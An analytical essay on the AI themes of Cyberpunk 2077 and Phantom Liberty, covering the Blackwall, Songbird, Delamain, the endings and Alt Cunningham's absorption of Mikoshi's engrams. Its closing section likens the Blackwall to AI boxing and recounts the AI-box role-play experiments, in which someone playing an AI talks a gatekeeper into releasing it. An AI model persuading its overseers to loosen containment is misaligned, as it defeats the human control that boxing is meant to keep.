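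The second season came out in October 2026 and takes place in 2078. It has new main characters and adds almost nothing about the Old Net. Its plot is about a stolen Arasaka datashard containing an engram called Capri, which the company designed as a substitute for a true AI. Such a substitute would have been useful to a company that wanted a true AI's abilities without breaking the post-war restrictions.

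Capri is effective only inside a suitable human host. When a netrunner named D installs the datashard, she takes over his body and attacks the city's electronics, and he remembers nothing afterwards. She later leaves part of herself in a sick teenager, Talia, whose nerve disease begins to reverse, and then takes full control of Talia's body. D takes the datashard back and agrees to live with Capri in his head, shortly before both of them apparently die. The season shows that a mind can possess people in Night City without ever having been behind the Blackwall.

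### Delamain, an AI at home in the city

Delamain, the AI that runs a taxi firm, does not appear to want to rule anybody. PC Gamer describes it as content to observe people and act in the physical world through its cars. If it did escape from beyond the Blackwall, its cars already give it the kind of physical form that the entities there want.

In the missions called "Epistrophy", seven of Delamain's cabs have stopped obeying it and developed personalities of their own, and it hires V to bring them back. One cab is suicidal, and another hates garden flamingos and wants V to help destroy them. The cabs are rogue AIs in the older books' sense, but they are mostly frightened or unhappy rather than dangerous.

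In "Don't Lose Your Mind", the conflict has spread to the firm's headquarters, and V has to settle it. V can reset Delamain's core, which restores the original personality and erases the new ones, or destroy it, which ends the original and frees the others. With enough computer skill, V can also merge them all into a single new mind.

Delamain itself asks V to reset the core, which is also the option closest to what NetWatch would do. Resetting treats the new personalities as a fault, although they can talk, make plans and object to going back. Destroying the core treats them as people but sacrifices the personality that hired V. Merging all the personalities avoids choosing a side, but it isn't obvious that any of them survives, just as it isn't clear that Alt survives in what she has become. As at the end of *Neuromancer*, the merger is between AIs, not between a human and a machine.

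## Phantom Liberty: a government uses what lies behind the wall

In the main game, it is mostly gangs and companies that try to get something across the Blackwall, but in the expansion, Phantom Liberty, the New United States of America (NUSA) does it. The NUSA is the successor to the old federal government and does not control Night City. Its president, Rosalind Myers, employs Song So Mi, a netrunner known as Songbird, who can reach through the wall but is dying from the work.

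The story begins when Songbird contacts V as President Myers's aircraft is about to crash in Dogtown, a lawless district that the warlord Kurt Hansen runs with his own militia. Songbird asks V to rescue Myers and promises a cure for the Relic in return. V saves Myers but loses contact with Songbird, and it turns out that Hansen is holding her. Myers then sends V to Solomon Reed, an agent who has been lying low in Night City for seven years, and he and V set out to get Songbird back.

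### Who gives the orders

According to Fextralife, Songbird was a teenager when the NUSA noticed her skill against advanced ICE and Reed began to train her. V later learns that the government had caught her hacking, and that Reed threatened to hand her over to NetWatch unless she left her friends and family and joined the Federal Intelligence Agency (FIA), the NUSA's spy service. Fextralife describes the same deal more favorably, saying that she received immunity. Myers then had her body altered by force so she could serve as a link between the Blackwall and the physical world.

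International law forbids probing the Blackwall, so the NUSA was making Songbird commit a much more serious crime than the one it had caught her for, and presumably one that NetWatch would have punished more severely.

Myers had sacrificed an agent before. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Reed led the FIA's agents in Night City during the Unification War of 2069 and 2070, when the NUSA fought the breakaway Free States. Arasaka, which supported the Free States, made Reed's death a condition of a ceasefire. Myers agreed and ordered Songbird to arrange it. Songbird sent Reed an escape route onto a train, then stopped answering when he mentioned a passenger with a gun. He found the carriage door locked, and Arasaka's troops shot him.

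Reed survived, and the NUSA declared him dead as a cover story. The FIA doesn't pay its sleeper agents, so he worked as a bouncer. He knows that his government sold him out, but he accepts it as "part of the job" and remains loyal. Songbird therefore has good reason to doubt his promise to help her. He may mean it, but Myers will decide what happens to her.

### What Songbird can do, and what it does to her

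Songbird first contacts V through the Relic. Game8 notes that she also upgrades it, giving V new combat abilities. She can switch Silverhand off too, whereas V's doctor could only explain what the Relic was doing.

Reed's team uses a netrunner called Slider to find Songbird. He makes contact and is shocked to discover that she has been going beyond the Blackwall just to talk to V. The Blackwall then overwhelms and kills him. Songbird has survived many such connections, presumably because of what Myers had done to her body.

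Songbird's most violent use of the Blackwall comes in the mission "The Killing Moon", as NUSA troops close in on her and V at Night City's spaceport. According to TV Tropes, she taps into the Blackwall, V shares the load, and together they hack everyone around them. This leaves her so weak that V has to carry her.

The damage to her mind is worse. At a party in Hansen's headquarters, she tells V that entities from beyond the wall are corrupting her mind. When V betrays her, she uses her powers to escape and falls into cyberpsychosis. PC Gamer's *All Cyberpunk 2077: Phantom Liberty endings* reports that she expects to eventually be lost in the Blackwall, endlessly trying to remember who she is.

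Bullet Points Monthly (2023) reads V and Songbird as mirror images, each trying to outwit the other to escape death. Their illnesses are also alike, since something digital is taking over both their minds. But V is being taken over by one man, whom V can talk to and even come to like, while Songbird doesn't know what is replacing her.

### Cynosure and the Neural Matrix

Militech had tried to capture rogue AIs for its own use before, in Project Cynosure, an abandoned program whose site lies under Dogtown. The Nerd Stash's *How to Complete Somewhat Damaged in Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty* quotes Silverhand calling it the "Cyberspace equivalent of a nuke". This suggests that Militech wanted a weapon, perhaps to counter Soulkiller, which it had feared since the Fourth Corporate War.

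Myers once ran Militech, according to TV Tropes, and her government is still closely tied to the company. She may well have known about Cynosure when she put Songbird to similar use. If so, she chose a riskier design in at least one respect, because Militech could lock up its facility when the project failed, but Songbird carries the connection wherever she goes.

The facility's Neural Matrix is the cure that Songbird has promised V. *Cyberpunk 2077 Phantom Liberty*, a portfolio page by veezen, an artist who worked on the expansion, shows the matrix as part of the Cynosure mainframe. Hansen has it by the time of the story. Songbird arranged the crash of Myers's aircraft as part of a deal with Hansen, evidently to get the matrix.

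The cure is a device from a project to capture AIs. It may work by separating a foreign mind from a human brain, though this is a guess. Songbird tells V that it can save both of them, but it works only once, and she has always meant to use it on herself.

### The choice between Songbird and Reed

The main decision comes about two-thirds of the way through the expansion, in the mission "Firestarter". Reed has given V an ICEbreaker, a device strong enough to disable even Songbird. Songbird has separately asked V to help her escape Hansen and the NUSA. V has to betray either Reed or Songbird.

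Paweł Sasko, who led the quest design, discussed the decision for the expansion's third anniversary in GamesRadar+'s *CD Projekt Red worked backwards from Cyberpunk 2077*. He says the team started with this choice, built the story backwards from it and rewrote scenes many times. In his view, both characters needed secrets, weaknesses and reasons that a player could understand. He never wanted the game to show which decision was correct.

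If V helps Songbird, they fight their way to a shuttle bound for the Moon, and she admits on the way that the cure can save only one of them. Reed is waiting at the shuttle. V can't persuade him to leave and must either shoot him or let him take Songbird.

If V helps Reed, Songbird realizes V has betrayed her and escapes. MaxTac, the police unit that deals with cyberpsychos, captures her. V and Reed attack its convoy, but she gets away again and hides in Cynosure. When V reaches her, she asks to die.

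| What V does | Songbird | Reed | Can V get a cure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts her on the shuttle | Free and presumably cured | Dead | No |
| Gives her up at the spaceport | In FIA custody | Alive | Yes |
| Kills her in Cynosure | Dead | Alive | No |
| Spares her in Cynosure | In FIA custody | Alive | Yes |

In both outcomes that offer V a cure, Myers also gets back her link through the Blackwall. The cure leads to an extra ending of the main game, set in 2079. In it, Reed has no news of Songbird but presumes she still works for Myers. If he is right, the NUSA has kept the connection open for two more years through someone who was already losing her mind to it. PC Gamer calls sparing her in Cynosure the most evil choice, because by then she is beyond saving.

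Killing her closes that connection for certain. Reed is disappointed at first, but according to the Cyberpunk Wiki, he later meets V on the basketball court where they first met and admits V was right. Because Reed wanted her alive more than anyone, his admission comes fairly close to indicating the correct decision, which the game isn't supposed to do.

Sending Songbird to the Moon also puts her out of Myers's reach, and it is the only outcome that might save her. But the cure takes place offscreen, and the person who arranged the flight may be a proxy for Mr. Blue Eyes. If Mr. Blue Eyes is an AI, then an AI may have helped her escape the ones behind the Blackwall.

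None of these outcomes weakens the AIs, and Myers could presumably alter another netrunner. This supports Yumol's complaint in *Monuments to Futility* that the people in power carry on unaffected whether V or Songbird survives.

### How "Somewhat Damaged" makes the player helpless

Only players who side with Reed see the inside of Cynosure, in the mission "Somewhat Damaged". In VULKK's *Cyberpunk 2077 Somewhat Damaged Walkthrough* (2023), V finds the truck that carried Songbird and follows the Blackwall traces she left. According to Gamer Guides, these lead through water and down a shaft to a hole with red light coming out of it. Reed identifies the place over the phone as the top-secret Cynosure. Then the line cuts out and Songbird takes it over.

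V connects to a terminal, and Songbird takes control of that too. Silverhand questions V's motives during a lift ride deeper into the facility, but Songbird soon cuts him off as well.

V then has to find two data terminals, Alpha and Bravo, while a many-legged Militech robot called Cerberus hunts through the rooms and air ducts. V can't hurt the robot and dies at once if caught, however strong a character the player has built.

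Sasko discussed the mission in a post on 30 November 2026, replying to a player who had commented on how different it felt. GamesRadar+'s *Cyberpunk 2077 lead says Phantom Liberty's scariest mission* quotes him calling it a deliberate change of genre that suits the story's themes. He describes the "slow loss of all the safety tools", such as the minimap and the markers that show where to go, ending with the loss of Silverhand. He connects that last loss to the expansion's opening, where Songbird first notices Silverhand and turns him off.

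In *W tamtej chwili Redzi celowo złamali zasady Cyberpunka 2077* ("At that moment CD Projekt Red deliberately broke Cyberpunk 2077's rules"), the Polish journalist Łysoń (2026) names two of the studio's inspirations as Alien: Isolation, a horror game about hiding from a monster, and Shelob, the giant spider in *The Lord of the Rings*. Alien: Isolation's makers designed their whole game around helplessness, whereas CD Projekt Red first had to take away the power that players had spent dozens of hours acquiring.

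Łysoń argues that the studio let players experience how powerful the AIs are and how little a human can do against them, instead of just telling them. Łysoń also warns that players may feel cheated when a game no longer respects the character they have built, but the technique works here because the game rarely uses it.

For one mission, the game takes away the map, the markers, the phone and Silverhand. All of these reach V through implants, so anyone who controls the implants can decide what V sees and whom V can talk to. The choice is clever because it gives the player a mild version of what is happening to Songbird.

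It is less clear that the player is experiencing the AIs' power. Songbird does most of the cutting off, and GamesRadar+ describes her setting the robot Cerberus on V as well, though the story hints that a rogue AI is controlling it. Both could be true, because by this point it is hard to distinguish Songbird from the AIs. But if she is in control, much of what frightens the player is the work of a desperate woman defending herself from someone who has just betrayed her.

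The robot is also less clever than it seems. According to Push Square, when it returns near the end, it follows a set route and never doubles back, so V can avoid it by circling a pillar. A player who notices this will probably be less afraid.

During this mission, V learns how Reed and Myers treated Songbird, and plays through a series of visions shortly before the last conversation with her. Players learn the best reasons to pity her after she has spent the mission terrorising them, and just before they decide whether she dies. Players who helped her escape never have to hide from Cerberus, and at the spaceport the Blackwall's power helps them.

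### Erebus, the Canto and Alt's warning

V can leave Cynosure with some of that power too. After the visions, V can take a component from Cerberus, and the bunker contains blueprints. Yoko, a netrunner with a shop in Night City's Kabuki market, decodes the component. According to GameSpot's *How To Get The Blackwall Quickhack And Erebus Weapon*, the player can then build either the Erebus submachine gun or the Militech Canto Mk.6 cyberdeck, but not both.

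Erebus does 100 per cent more damage with headshots and penetrates armour 25 per cent better. The game describes the weapon's bullets as carrying dark energy from beyond the Blackwall, and they are especially effective against enemies with little health left. The Canto provides a Blackwall quickhack, which V uses to attack an enemy's systems from a distance. Destructoid calls both items "Blackwall-enhanced gear" and takes them as a sign that the wall is imperfect.

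It is strange that a robot from an abandoned project contains anything from beyond the wall. Militech may have captured an AI, or part of one, before ending the project. Or something may have entered the robot when Songbird connected to the Blackwall from the facility.

A player who builds either item is doing roughly what Myers did, using the AIs because they make a good weapon. GameSpot's list of Erebus's features includes nothing that harms V. This undercuts the story a little, because Songbird's contact with the AIs is destroying her.

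Alt Cunningham suggests that there may be consequences later. In her speech to players who have finished the expansion, she says the entities want a "tangible form", which seems to mean bodies or machines through which they can act in the physical world. She also warns, in lines quoted by PC Gamer, that V will bring the day they gain it closer by carrying an object of theirs that is a deadly weapon to V but "a backdoor to the future" for the entities.

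Alt doesn't name the object. PC Gamer suggests it is the Relic, Silverhand or one of the Blackwall weapons. Erebus and the Canto fit the word "weapon" best, but only players who sided with Reed can have them. If she says the same thing to players who helped Songbird, she must mean something else.

The Relic is then the best candidate, since it is certainly deadly to V. In another scene that requires finishing the expansion, V tells Anders Hellman, the engineer behind the Relic, about these encounters with the Blackwall. He seems frightened, because the chip has behaved in ways he never planned for.

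### Whether the sequel will continue the story

Many players took Alt's speech as a hint about the next game. GamesRadar+'s *Phantom Liberty players think they've found a tease for Cyberpunk 2077's sequel* collects some of their theories. One Reddit user predicts that sufficiently advanced implants will let the AIs possess people like demons. Another suspects that cyberpsychosis is already an early form of such possession. PC Gamer's reporter also wondered whether the scene was setting up a sequel.

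These are guesses, but they have some basis, since Gabe Amatangelo directed the expansion and is also directing the sequel, Cyberpunk 2. However, GamingBolt's *Cyberpunk 2 Director Had An "Idea in the Beginning* reports him saying in October 2026 that the original idea evolves as more people get involved. Even a hint that the writers intended in 2023 may therefore no longer match the plan.

CD Projekt Red does not appear to have said whether the sequel will return to the Blackwall. According to GAMINGbible's *Cyberpunk 2* (2026), the game was still in pre-production in October, with no release date. VGC's *Cyberpunk 2's development team has grown, with plans to get even bigger* (2026) put the team at almost 200 developers in late November.

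### Hostile AIs or the people who use them

In an academic review of the expansion, Dolniakova (2023) connects the AI that "infects" one of its characters with worries about real AI development, in which companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are investing billions of dollars. This reading treats the AI itself as the main source of danger, and the plot partly supports it. Contact with the Blackwall kills Slider within moments and is slowly destroying Songbird. If Alt is right, the entities want a way into the physical world, and they would presumably want it even if Myers had left them alone.

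In the expansion's main story, the AIs harm people only through connections that humans made. Myers turned Songbird into a link to them, Reed's team put Slider in touch with Songbird, and Militech went looking for AIs to capture. Most of the rogue AIs were built as military weapons, and their makers lost control of them when Bartmoss's programs freed them. Myers is trying to use them as weapons again.

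Bullet Points Monthly focuses more on the humans. It describes the characters as trying to escape dead ends caused by their own mistakes or other people's abuses of power. It hardly mentions the AIs and treats Songbird's condition as a terminal illness. Much of the story would still work if her job were poisoning her in a more ordinary way.

The institutions are mostly to blame for what happens in Phantom Liberty, though not for the larger danger that Alt describes. Myers would have traded Reed's life for a ceasefire even if there were no AIs. The AIs would still be testing the wall without Myers, but Songbird would not be dying.

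In this setting, Myers could reasonably fear that a government that left the AIs alone might face a company that hadn't, since Arasaka has Soulkiller and has sent children into the Old Net. That fear doesn't justify forcing the work on Songbird, whom she had blackmailed. Doing so also harmed Myers's own security, because Songbird became desperate enough to bring down the president's aircraft.

Reed shows how such an institution can do harm through people who mean well. He blackmailed Songbird into joining the FIA and now sincerely wants to save her, but the only help he can offer is to return her to Myers. Two years later, he can't find out what happened to her.

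## Leaving with Alt: the endings and the idea of merger

V has to give up Songbird to get the government's cure. Alt Cunningham offers V another way to survive in exchange for access to Mikoshi, where Arasaka keeps its engrams. V and Silverhand make this deal with her beyond the Blackwall in "Transmission". If V goes through with it, either V or Silverhand leaves with her for good, and the reading of the game as a story about merger is based mostly on that departure.

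### What Alt offers

According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Alt doesn't see why V's illness should concern her until V and Silverhand offer to take her to Mikoshi, which has technology she needs. She then proposes that they destroy Mikoshi and that she try to save V. She would run Soulkiller on V, which would kill V but produce an engram, and then transfer the engram back into the body, where V's brain could overwrite Silverhand.

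It is a little puzzling that Alt needs Mikoshi for this, since her own program could already return a mind to its body in 2013. Perhaps she can't reach a living brain without Arasaka's equipment, or the Relic has made V's case harder. She may also want Mikoshi and see V's illness as her chance to get it. What Arasaka did to her is reason enough to want its store of engrams gone.

Hanako Arasaka makes V a competing offer. Her brother Yorinobu has murdered their father, Saburo, and taken over the company, and she promises that Arasaka will treat V in return for help against him. In the mission "Nocturne Op55N1", V meets Hanako, then goes to the roof above a shop run by Misty, a tarot reader, to decide what to do. Hanako's help is always available, as Strádal explains in *Narrative Complexity, Realism and Immersive Gaming in Cyberpunk 2077* (2022), a Czech master's thesis. V can ask friends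 to help attack Arasaka only after doing enough side missions for them.

### The attack on Mikoshi

One of these friends is Panam Palmer, whose nomad clan, the Aldecaldos, digs its way in. In the Gamer Guides walkthrough, the clan uses an armoured vehicle called a basilisk to reach a drill, which opens a passage to a chamber under Arasaka Tower where robots patrol. A maintenance tunnel leads from there to Mikoshi.

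V can instead ask Rogue, Silverhand's former lover, for help. Silverhand then takes control of V's body and attacks with her. Destructoid's *Cyberpunk 2077 Johnny Silverhand Ending* also describes a secret route, in which Silverhand suggests attacking without help if the player hesitates for about three minutes over whom to call. If V dies on the way, the credits roll.

According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, once inside, Alt takes control of the tower, kills every employee in the area around Mikoshi and warns V that an elite soldier is coming. This is Adam Smasher, who killed Silverhand in the tabletop version of the 2023 raid. V has to defeat him but, as Strádal notes, can then let him live. Nothing suggests that Alt gave the staff a chance to survive, though some of them were presumably technicians.

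Alt then destroys Mikoshi's virtual space. According to the wiki, she "forced all the occupants to merge with her". The occupants include paying clients of Secure Your Soul and people whom Arasaka attacked with Soulkiller. Saburo, the company's former head, was also a client, so if his engram was there, Alt has absorbed it too.

At the access point, Alt tells V to plug in and submerge so that the connection doesn't fry V. She then uses Soulkiller to separate V's mind from Silverhand's, but she can't repair the damage to V's body. The body would live for about six months with V in it. It would accept Silverhand without difficulty, because the Relic has been adapting it to him since V was shot.

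In Strádal's thesis, by contrast, Alt cannot stop the chip from erasing V's personality, so she offers V a place in cyberspace. The wiki's version fits the later scenes better, because a V who returns to the body is still recognisably V in the epilogues, and the problem by then is that the body suits somebody else.

### Who gets the body

Alt asks whoever doesn't take the body to go back beyond the Blackwall with her. V can return to the body while Silverhand goes with Alt, or V can go with Alt while Silverhand keeps the body, an ending called Temperance. They can't both return, and neither can stay in Mikoshi because Alt has destroyed it.

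The player chooses between entering a well, which leads back to the body, and crossing a bridge, which leads away with Alt. If Panam helped, the player makes this choice as V. If Rogue helped, according to Game8, the player is still controlling Silverhand and makes the choice as him, so he takes the body if he enters the well.

If V takes the body after Rogue's attack, the epilogue is The Sun. V becomes a legend in Night City and the owner of the Afterlife, the mercenaries' club that Rogue used to run. In Gamepressure's account, V's partner wants them both to leave the city, but V refuses because of one more important job, the theft from the Crystal Palace. Mr. Blue Eyes has promised to help V survive in return. If V takes the body after the Aldecaldos' attack, the epilogue is The Star, in which V leaves Night City with the clan, who say they know someone who might help. V is still dying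 in both epilogues.

Alt plays no part in The Devil, the ending that follows from accepting Hanako's offer. V helps Hanako oust Yorinobu, and Saburo's engram then takes over Yorinobu's body. Arasaka removes the Relic, but V is still dying and can either sign a contract with the company or go home to Earth. According to Game8, if V signs, V's body dies and Arasaka keeps the mind, perhaps to give it a body one day. Game8 describes this as becoming Arasaka's property and considers V better off going home.

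Phantom Liberty adds an ending called The Tower. In Push Square's summary, V accepts the NUSA's offer and wakes in a hospital room with Reed watching over the bed. V has been in a coma for two years and is cured of the Relic, but can no longer use the implants a mercenary depends on. Silverhand is gone, and this ending doesn't give him the option of leaving with Alt.

Guides count the endings differently. RPG Site's *Cyberpunk 2077 Endings guide* separates the finale (the last missions) from the epilogue, because several finales can lead to the same epilogue. It counts six endings, including the expansion's. Game8 counts seven, and Strádal, writing before the expansion, describes four main ones. The table lists the endings by epilogue and splits The Devil in two because V's last decision there changes who has the body.

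| Ending | How V gets there | Is Alt involved? | Who keeps the body? | Who crosses the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | Attack with Rogue, or the secret attack | Yes | V, for about six months | Silverhand |
| The Star | Attack with the Aldecaldos | Yes | V, for about six months | Silverhand |
| Temperance | Any of these attacks | Yes | Silverhand | V |
| The Devil, contract refused | Hanako's offer | No | V, for a few months | Nobody |
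| The Devil, contract signed | Hanako's offer | No | Nobody, and Arasaka stores V's engram | Nobody |
| The Tower | The NUSA's cure | No | V | Nobody |
| Suicide | V's choice on the roof | No | Nobody | Nobody |

Alt leaves with somebody in every ending that involves her. Destructoid points out that the game has no timer on V's life, so a player who dislikes all these outcomes can put off the last mission indefinitely.

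### Does V merge with Alt?

V may no longer count as human when joining Alt, because Alt has just turned V into an engram. If uploaded people are AIs, as in Cyberpunk RED, this would be a merger of two AIs, like the pair at the end of *Neuromancer* or Delamain and its cabs, rather than of human and machine. That definition seems too strict, since V had a working brain a few minutes earlier and Alt was once human too. It is harder to tell whether V and Alt merge at all.

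The best evidence that whoever leaves with Alt merges with her is what she has just done to everyone else in Mikoshi. If she merged with the stored engrams, she could presumably merge with one more, and she asks for the leftover mind almost immediately afterwards. Gamepressure also writes that Silverhand, when he is the one who leaves, goes with Alt into cyberspace and "becomes part of its code". But "its" seems to refer to cyberspace, and becoming part of cyberspace isn't quite the same as becoming part of Alt.

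The ending's name may be another clue to a merger. The traditional Temperance card shows an angel pouring liquid from one cup into another, and tarot readers often take it to mean blending. But the picture fits Silverhand at least as well, since his mind has moved from a chip into V's body.

The word "merge" is also imprecise, since fans evidently use it for a mind entering a computer. Game8 says that V can "merge with Mikoshi" by accepting Arasaka's contract, although V would only become one more engram in storage. The wiki says more specifically that the stored minds merge with Alt herself, but this is a summary and not a line from the game.

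The game doesn't show what becomes of V. The Temperance epilogue, a mission called "New Dawn Fades", follows Silverhand. According to Fextralife's *New Dawn Fades*, he meets a neighbour called Steve, buys a guitar and visits the columbarium, where he leaves a memento in a niche he has ordered. Then he takes a bus out of the city.

The niche suggests that Silverhand is mourning V, but in the mission's journal text he addresses V as someone who may be out there somewhere, and adds "and I think you are". Alt also has a niche in the columbarium and is still very active, so the memorial is weak evidence that V is dead. Silverhand was next to V when it began, but he doesn't seem to know what happened.

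If V did join Alt, the merger may have changed only V. After absorbing the contents of Mikoshi, Alt carries on with the same plan and makes the same kind of cold offer as before. A being that had just merged with politicians, religious leaders and oil executives might be expected to show it somehow. She also seems not to care whether V or Silverhand comes along, which would be strange if she expected the newcomer to change her.

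V's share in such a being would probably be tiny. Arasaka's notes on Secure Your Soul give clients numbers that go up to at least 218. If about 200 of their engrams reached Mikoshi, Alt blended them all equally with herself, and V then joined on the same terms, V would make up about half of one per cent of the merged being. Including Soulkiller's victims would lower that figure further. Minds may not combine in proportions like this, but equal blending is a generous assumption about V's share, because Alt was already far more powerful than any of the engrams.

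Alt also talks about the woman she came from as a source of data, which is discouraging because she may treat V as another. If she does, the merged AI would have V's memories but would not be V in any useful sense.

A more hopeful possibility is that V doesn't merge with anyone. Dot Esports suggests that V may find a second life beyond the Blackwall. In the tabletop history, Alt founded refuges where uploaded people lived as separate residents, so she knows how to keep a mind without absorbing it. V might be living in a place like that, in which case Temperance would not be a merger.

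Alt's speech to players who have finished Phantom Liberty makes it harder to tell what she is. In the lines that PC Gamer quotes, she refers to V's world as "your reality" and to the entities beyond the wall as "them", as though she belonged to neither group. She also says the entities have "infinite permutability", which seems to mean that they can take any number of forms. If Alt has some of the same ability, V might join her for some purposes and remain separate for others, though nothing else in the game helps to show whether this is so.

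### V and Silverhand

V and Silverhand are a better example of a human mind joining with a machine, since Silverhand is an engram, a form of AI, and shares V's brain for most of the game. In the mission "Life During Wartime", Anders Hellman tells V, "You're both yourself and Silverhand, simultaneously." Montanari (2025), in *Never Fade Away*, an Italian ethnographic study of transhumanism in the game, interprets this as a mutual adaptation in which each has access to the other's memories and thoughts. Strádal also describes their personalities as merging.

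The merger between V and Silverhand is incomplete because the Relic, left alone, will replace V. Silverhand would then have a new body and keep whatever he had picked up from V. Until that happens, the two seem to influence each other, which no one can show is true of Alt and her engrams.

When Alt separates V and Silverhand, she undoes the game's closest thing to a merger. Montanari observes that whoever keeps the body feels empty and melancholy in every epilogue except suicide. If Silverhand keeps it, he says that he is wiser now and that he couldn't forget V, since "I'm wearin' your goddamn face". Shortly before the ending, Misty tells V that V's future is Silverhand's and Silverhand's is V's. The two have changed each other, but each is still a distinct person who can miss the other.

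### Who agreed to what

V, who is dying and has no good alternatives, agrees to Alt's plan believing it might be a cure. Only after Alt has Mikoshi does V learn that even with the cure, V will have about six months to live. Whether Alt misled V on purpose is unclear. She promised only to try, and she wrote Soulkiller but had no part in building the Relic, so she may not have known how much damage it had done. V's doctor had also warned early on that the chip was rebuilding V's brain. But Alt was the expert, and by the time V learned the bad news, she no longer needed V's help.

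Hanako's treatment disappoints V in much the same way. In both cases, whoever makes the offer gets what they want before V learns what V will get.

By the time V chooses between the well and the bridge, Alt has told V about the six months, but nobody has explained what going with Alt involves, so the decision isn't a free one. The game's tarot cards don't explain it either. According to Moyzhes and Sebag, once V has found nearly all the cards hidden around the city, Misty lays out four that stand for the possible endings, including Temperance. Neither she nor the card descriptions give any concrete information about those endings. Moyzhes and Sebag see this as an invitation to follow intuition like a mystic, but intuition is a rather weak basis for deciding to give up one's body.

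Alt has also removed the alternatives. Before the attack, an engram without a body could have stayed in Mikoshi, a prison from which Arasaka at least planned to return people to bodies. After the attack, the leftover mind can go with Alt or, presumably, cease to exist.

On Rogue's route, V's consent is doubtful. V lets Silverhand use the body for the attack, and he is still in control of it when Alt explains the choice. Gamepressure says he can therefore do "what he thinks is right with it". If he takes the body, he has made the decision for V and benefits at V's expense. V may well accept this, since the two can be close friends by then, but V only agreed to lend him the body for one night.

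The stored minds are in a worse position, because the Cyberpunk Wiki says that Alt forced them. Secure Your Soul's clients had agreed to let Arasaka store them, but not to become part of a rogue AI. Soulkiller's victims had not agreed even to storage. A group of Buddhist monks in the game has a sensible standard for such cases. They refuse implants, but according to Strádal they don't object to transferring a consciousness as long as the person is at peace with it. V could meet that condition in Temperance, but nobody asked the people in Mikoshi.

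There is still a good case that Alt freed them. According to the Cyberpunk Wiki, Arasaka was secretly searching its clients' minds for data. The engrams had no way to leave, and the victims had been there against their will from the start. Alt knew what this was like from her own years in Arasaka's computers, and she could reasonably think that almost anything was better than leaving them there.

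Alt may not have had time to ask the minds stored in Mikoshi, either. Spider Murphy didn't ask Alt before scattering her into the Net in 2023, and few people would blame Murphy for that. But Murphy meant to put her friend back together, and no account of the attack on Mikoshi mentions a plan to separate the stored minds again. If Alt meant to rescue them, it is odd that she didn't take them to one of her refuges or keep them apart until she could.

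Their relatives, too, lost the chance to talk to the dead through Arasaka's service. The service was exploitative, but some of those conversations must have mattered to the relatives.

Alt ended an indefensible captivity, but in doing so she may have ended the captives' existence as separate people. Most of the objection to what she did disappears if they survive within her as individuals, but otherwise she has used them much as Arasaka did.

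### How critics and scholars read the endings

Strádal compares the choice with the Deus Ex games, another cyberpunk series, in which the final decision affects all of humanity. In one ending of the first Deus Ex (2000), the hero merges with an AI called Helios to govern the world together. The decision in Cyberpunk 2077 concerns only V and Silverhand. Strádal thinks this gives it less impact but makes it more emotionally involving.

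The comparison may also explain why reading Temperance as a merger feels incomplete. In Deus Ex, the merger has a purpose that the hero can accept or reject, and Helios wants the hero in particular. V joins Alt, if V joins her at all, because V and Silverhand share one body and Silverhand is keeping it. A player who chooses Temperance is usually deciding about Silverhand's future and may hardly think about what Alt will do with V.

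Montanari reads the endings as a criticism of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as illness and death. Some transhumanists hope to copy their minds into computers, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected to become possible around 2030. In Cyberpunk 2077 this is already possible, but it doesn't save V. Montanari argues that the game never lets V identify a right choice, including the last one. Nor has technology produced a new species in Night City, where people still want better cars, better jobs, sex and prestige.

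Montanari also draws on two critics of transhumanism, Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel, who consider suffering and death important in forming character. On this view, bonds between people preserve them better than uploading does. Silverhand wrote the song "Never Fade Away" after losing Alt, and Montanari suggests that it can keep her from fading in a way that Soulkiller can't.

This is persuasive about the city but less so about Alt. She has left her body behind, has changed so much that she no longer claims to be Alt Cunningham, and can take over Arasaka Tower by herself. If anyone in the game has moved past the human condition, she has. Montanari could reply that she doesn't make this look appealing, but the game still contains something like a posthuman being, and V can leave with her.

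Malolot (2024), a student analysis of the game's story in *Game Narrative Review*, treats the choice in Mikoshi as one about whether V or Silverhand dies, not about merger, because removing Silverhand's engram effectively kills him, while letting him stay condemns V. This reading is too simple if the one who leaves survives with Alt, but it is probably close to how many players experience the scene, since they never see that person again.

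In Bullet Points Monthly, the critic Reid McCarter considers the same question in terms of sacrifice. He recalls a character in the main story, presumably Alt, who says that an "animal instinct" for survival has stayed with her even without her body. Another character answers that this instinct is part of being human, "but so is denying it". McCarter agrees with the second speaker and argues that people may protect the value of life only by being able to give it up. The exchange also suggests a motive for Alt to absorb Mikoshi besides revenge or rescue. She may still want to survive, and more minds may make her safer.

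It is hard to read this ending as both a sacrifice and a merger. If V lives on inside a greater being, V hasn't given up much, and Silverhand's grief in the epilogue is partly a mistake. If V has died for him, there is nobody left to merge. The friends who call during the credits seem to believe V is dead. Dot Esports notes that some of them won't accept what has happened, although V might have a second life beyond the Blackwall.

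Critics of The Tower also focus on what V gives up. Kotaku Australia's *Phantom Liberty's New Ending Is the Perfect Coda to Cyberpunk 2077* (2023) argues that a morally clean escape would seem out of place in this world, and that the ending works because V has to sell out Songbird. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk 2077's new ending is its most heartbreaking, and worth returning for* is by a critic who normally can't bear to change a decision in a game but was glad to have tried this ending. The Tower is the only ending in which V is certainly cured and alive. It is also the furthest from a merger, since V loses Silverhand, most of V's implants and any part in Alt's plans.

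CD Projekt Red doesn't appear to have explained what Alt does with whoever follows her. In the game, Alt tells V how long the body will last but not what life with her would be like, and even Silverhand, who knew her better than anyone, can only guess.

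## Does the story show containment failing?

The Blackwall resembles AI boxing, a real proposal to confine a powerful AI. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a page on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, defines boxing as isolating the AI so that it can't interact with the world, except for limited communication with a human go-between. The hope is that a boxed AI would be harmless even if it were unfriendly.

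### Why people doubt boxing

The go-between is there because an AI that couldn't tell anyone anything would be useless. But even if the isolation works technically, a very intelligent AI might persuade this person to let it out, and according to LessWrong, a box is unlikely to hold in the long term. The AI may not even need a good argument, because someone who expects a cure or a fortune from it already has a reason to open the box.

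A few people have tried to test whether an AI could talk its way out, using a role-playing game. One person plays the AI and tries to convince another, the gatekeeper, by text to open the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong, played the AI five times against people who had approached him, and each gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours. Justin Corwin played it 26 times with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong, both won many of their games but not all. The titles of three 2013 posts by a user called Tuxedage add up to two wins and three losses.

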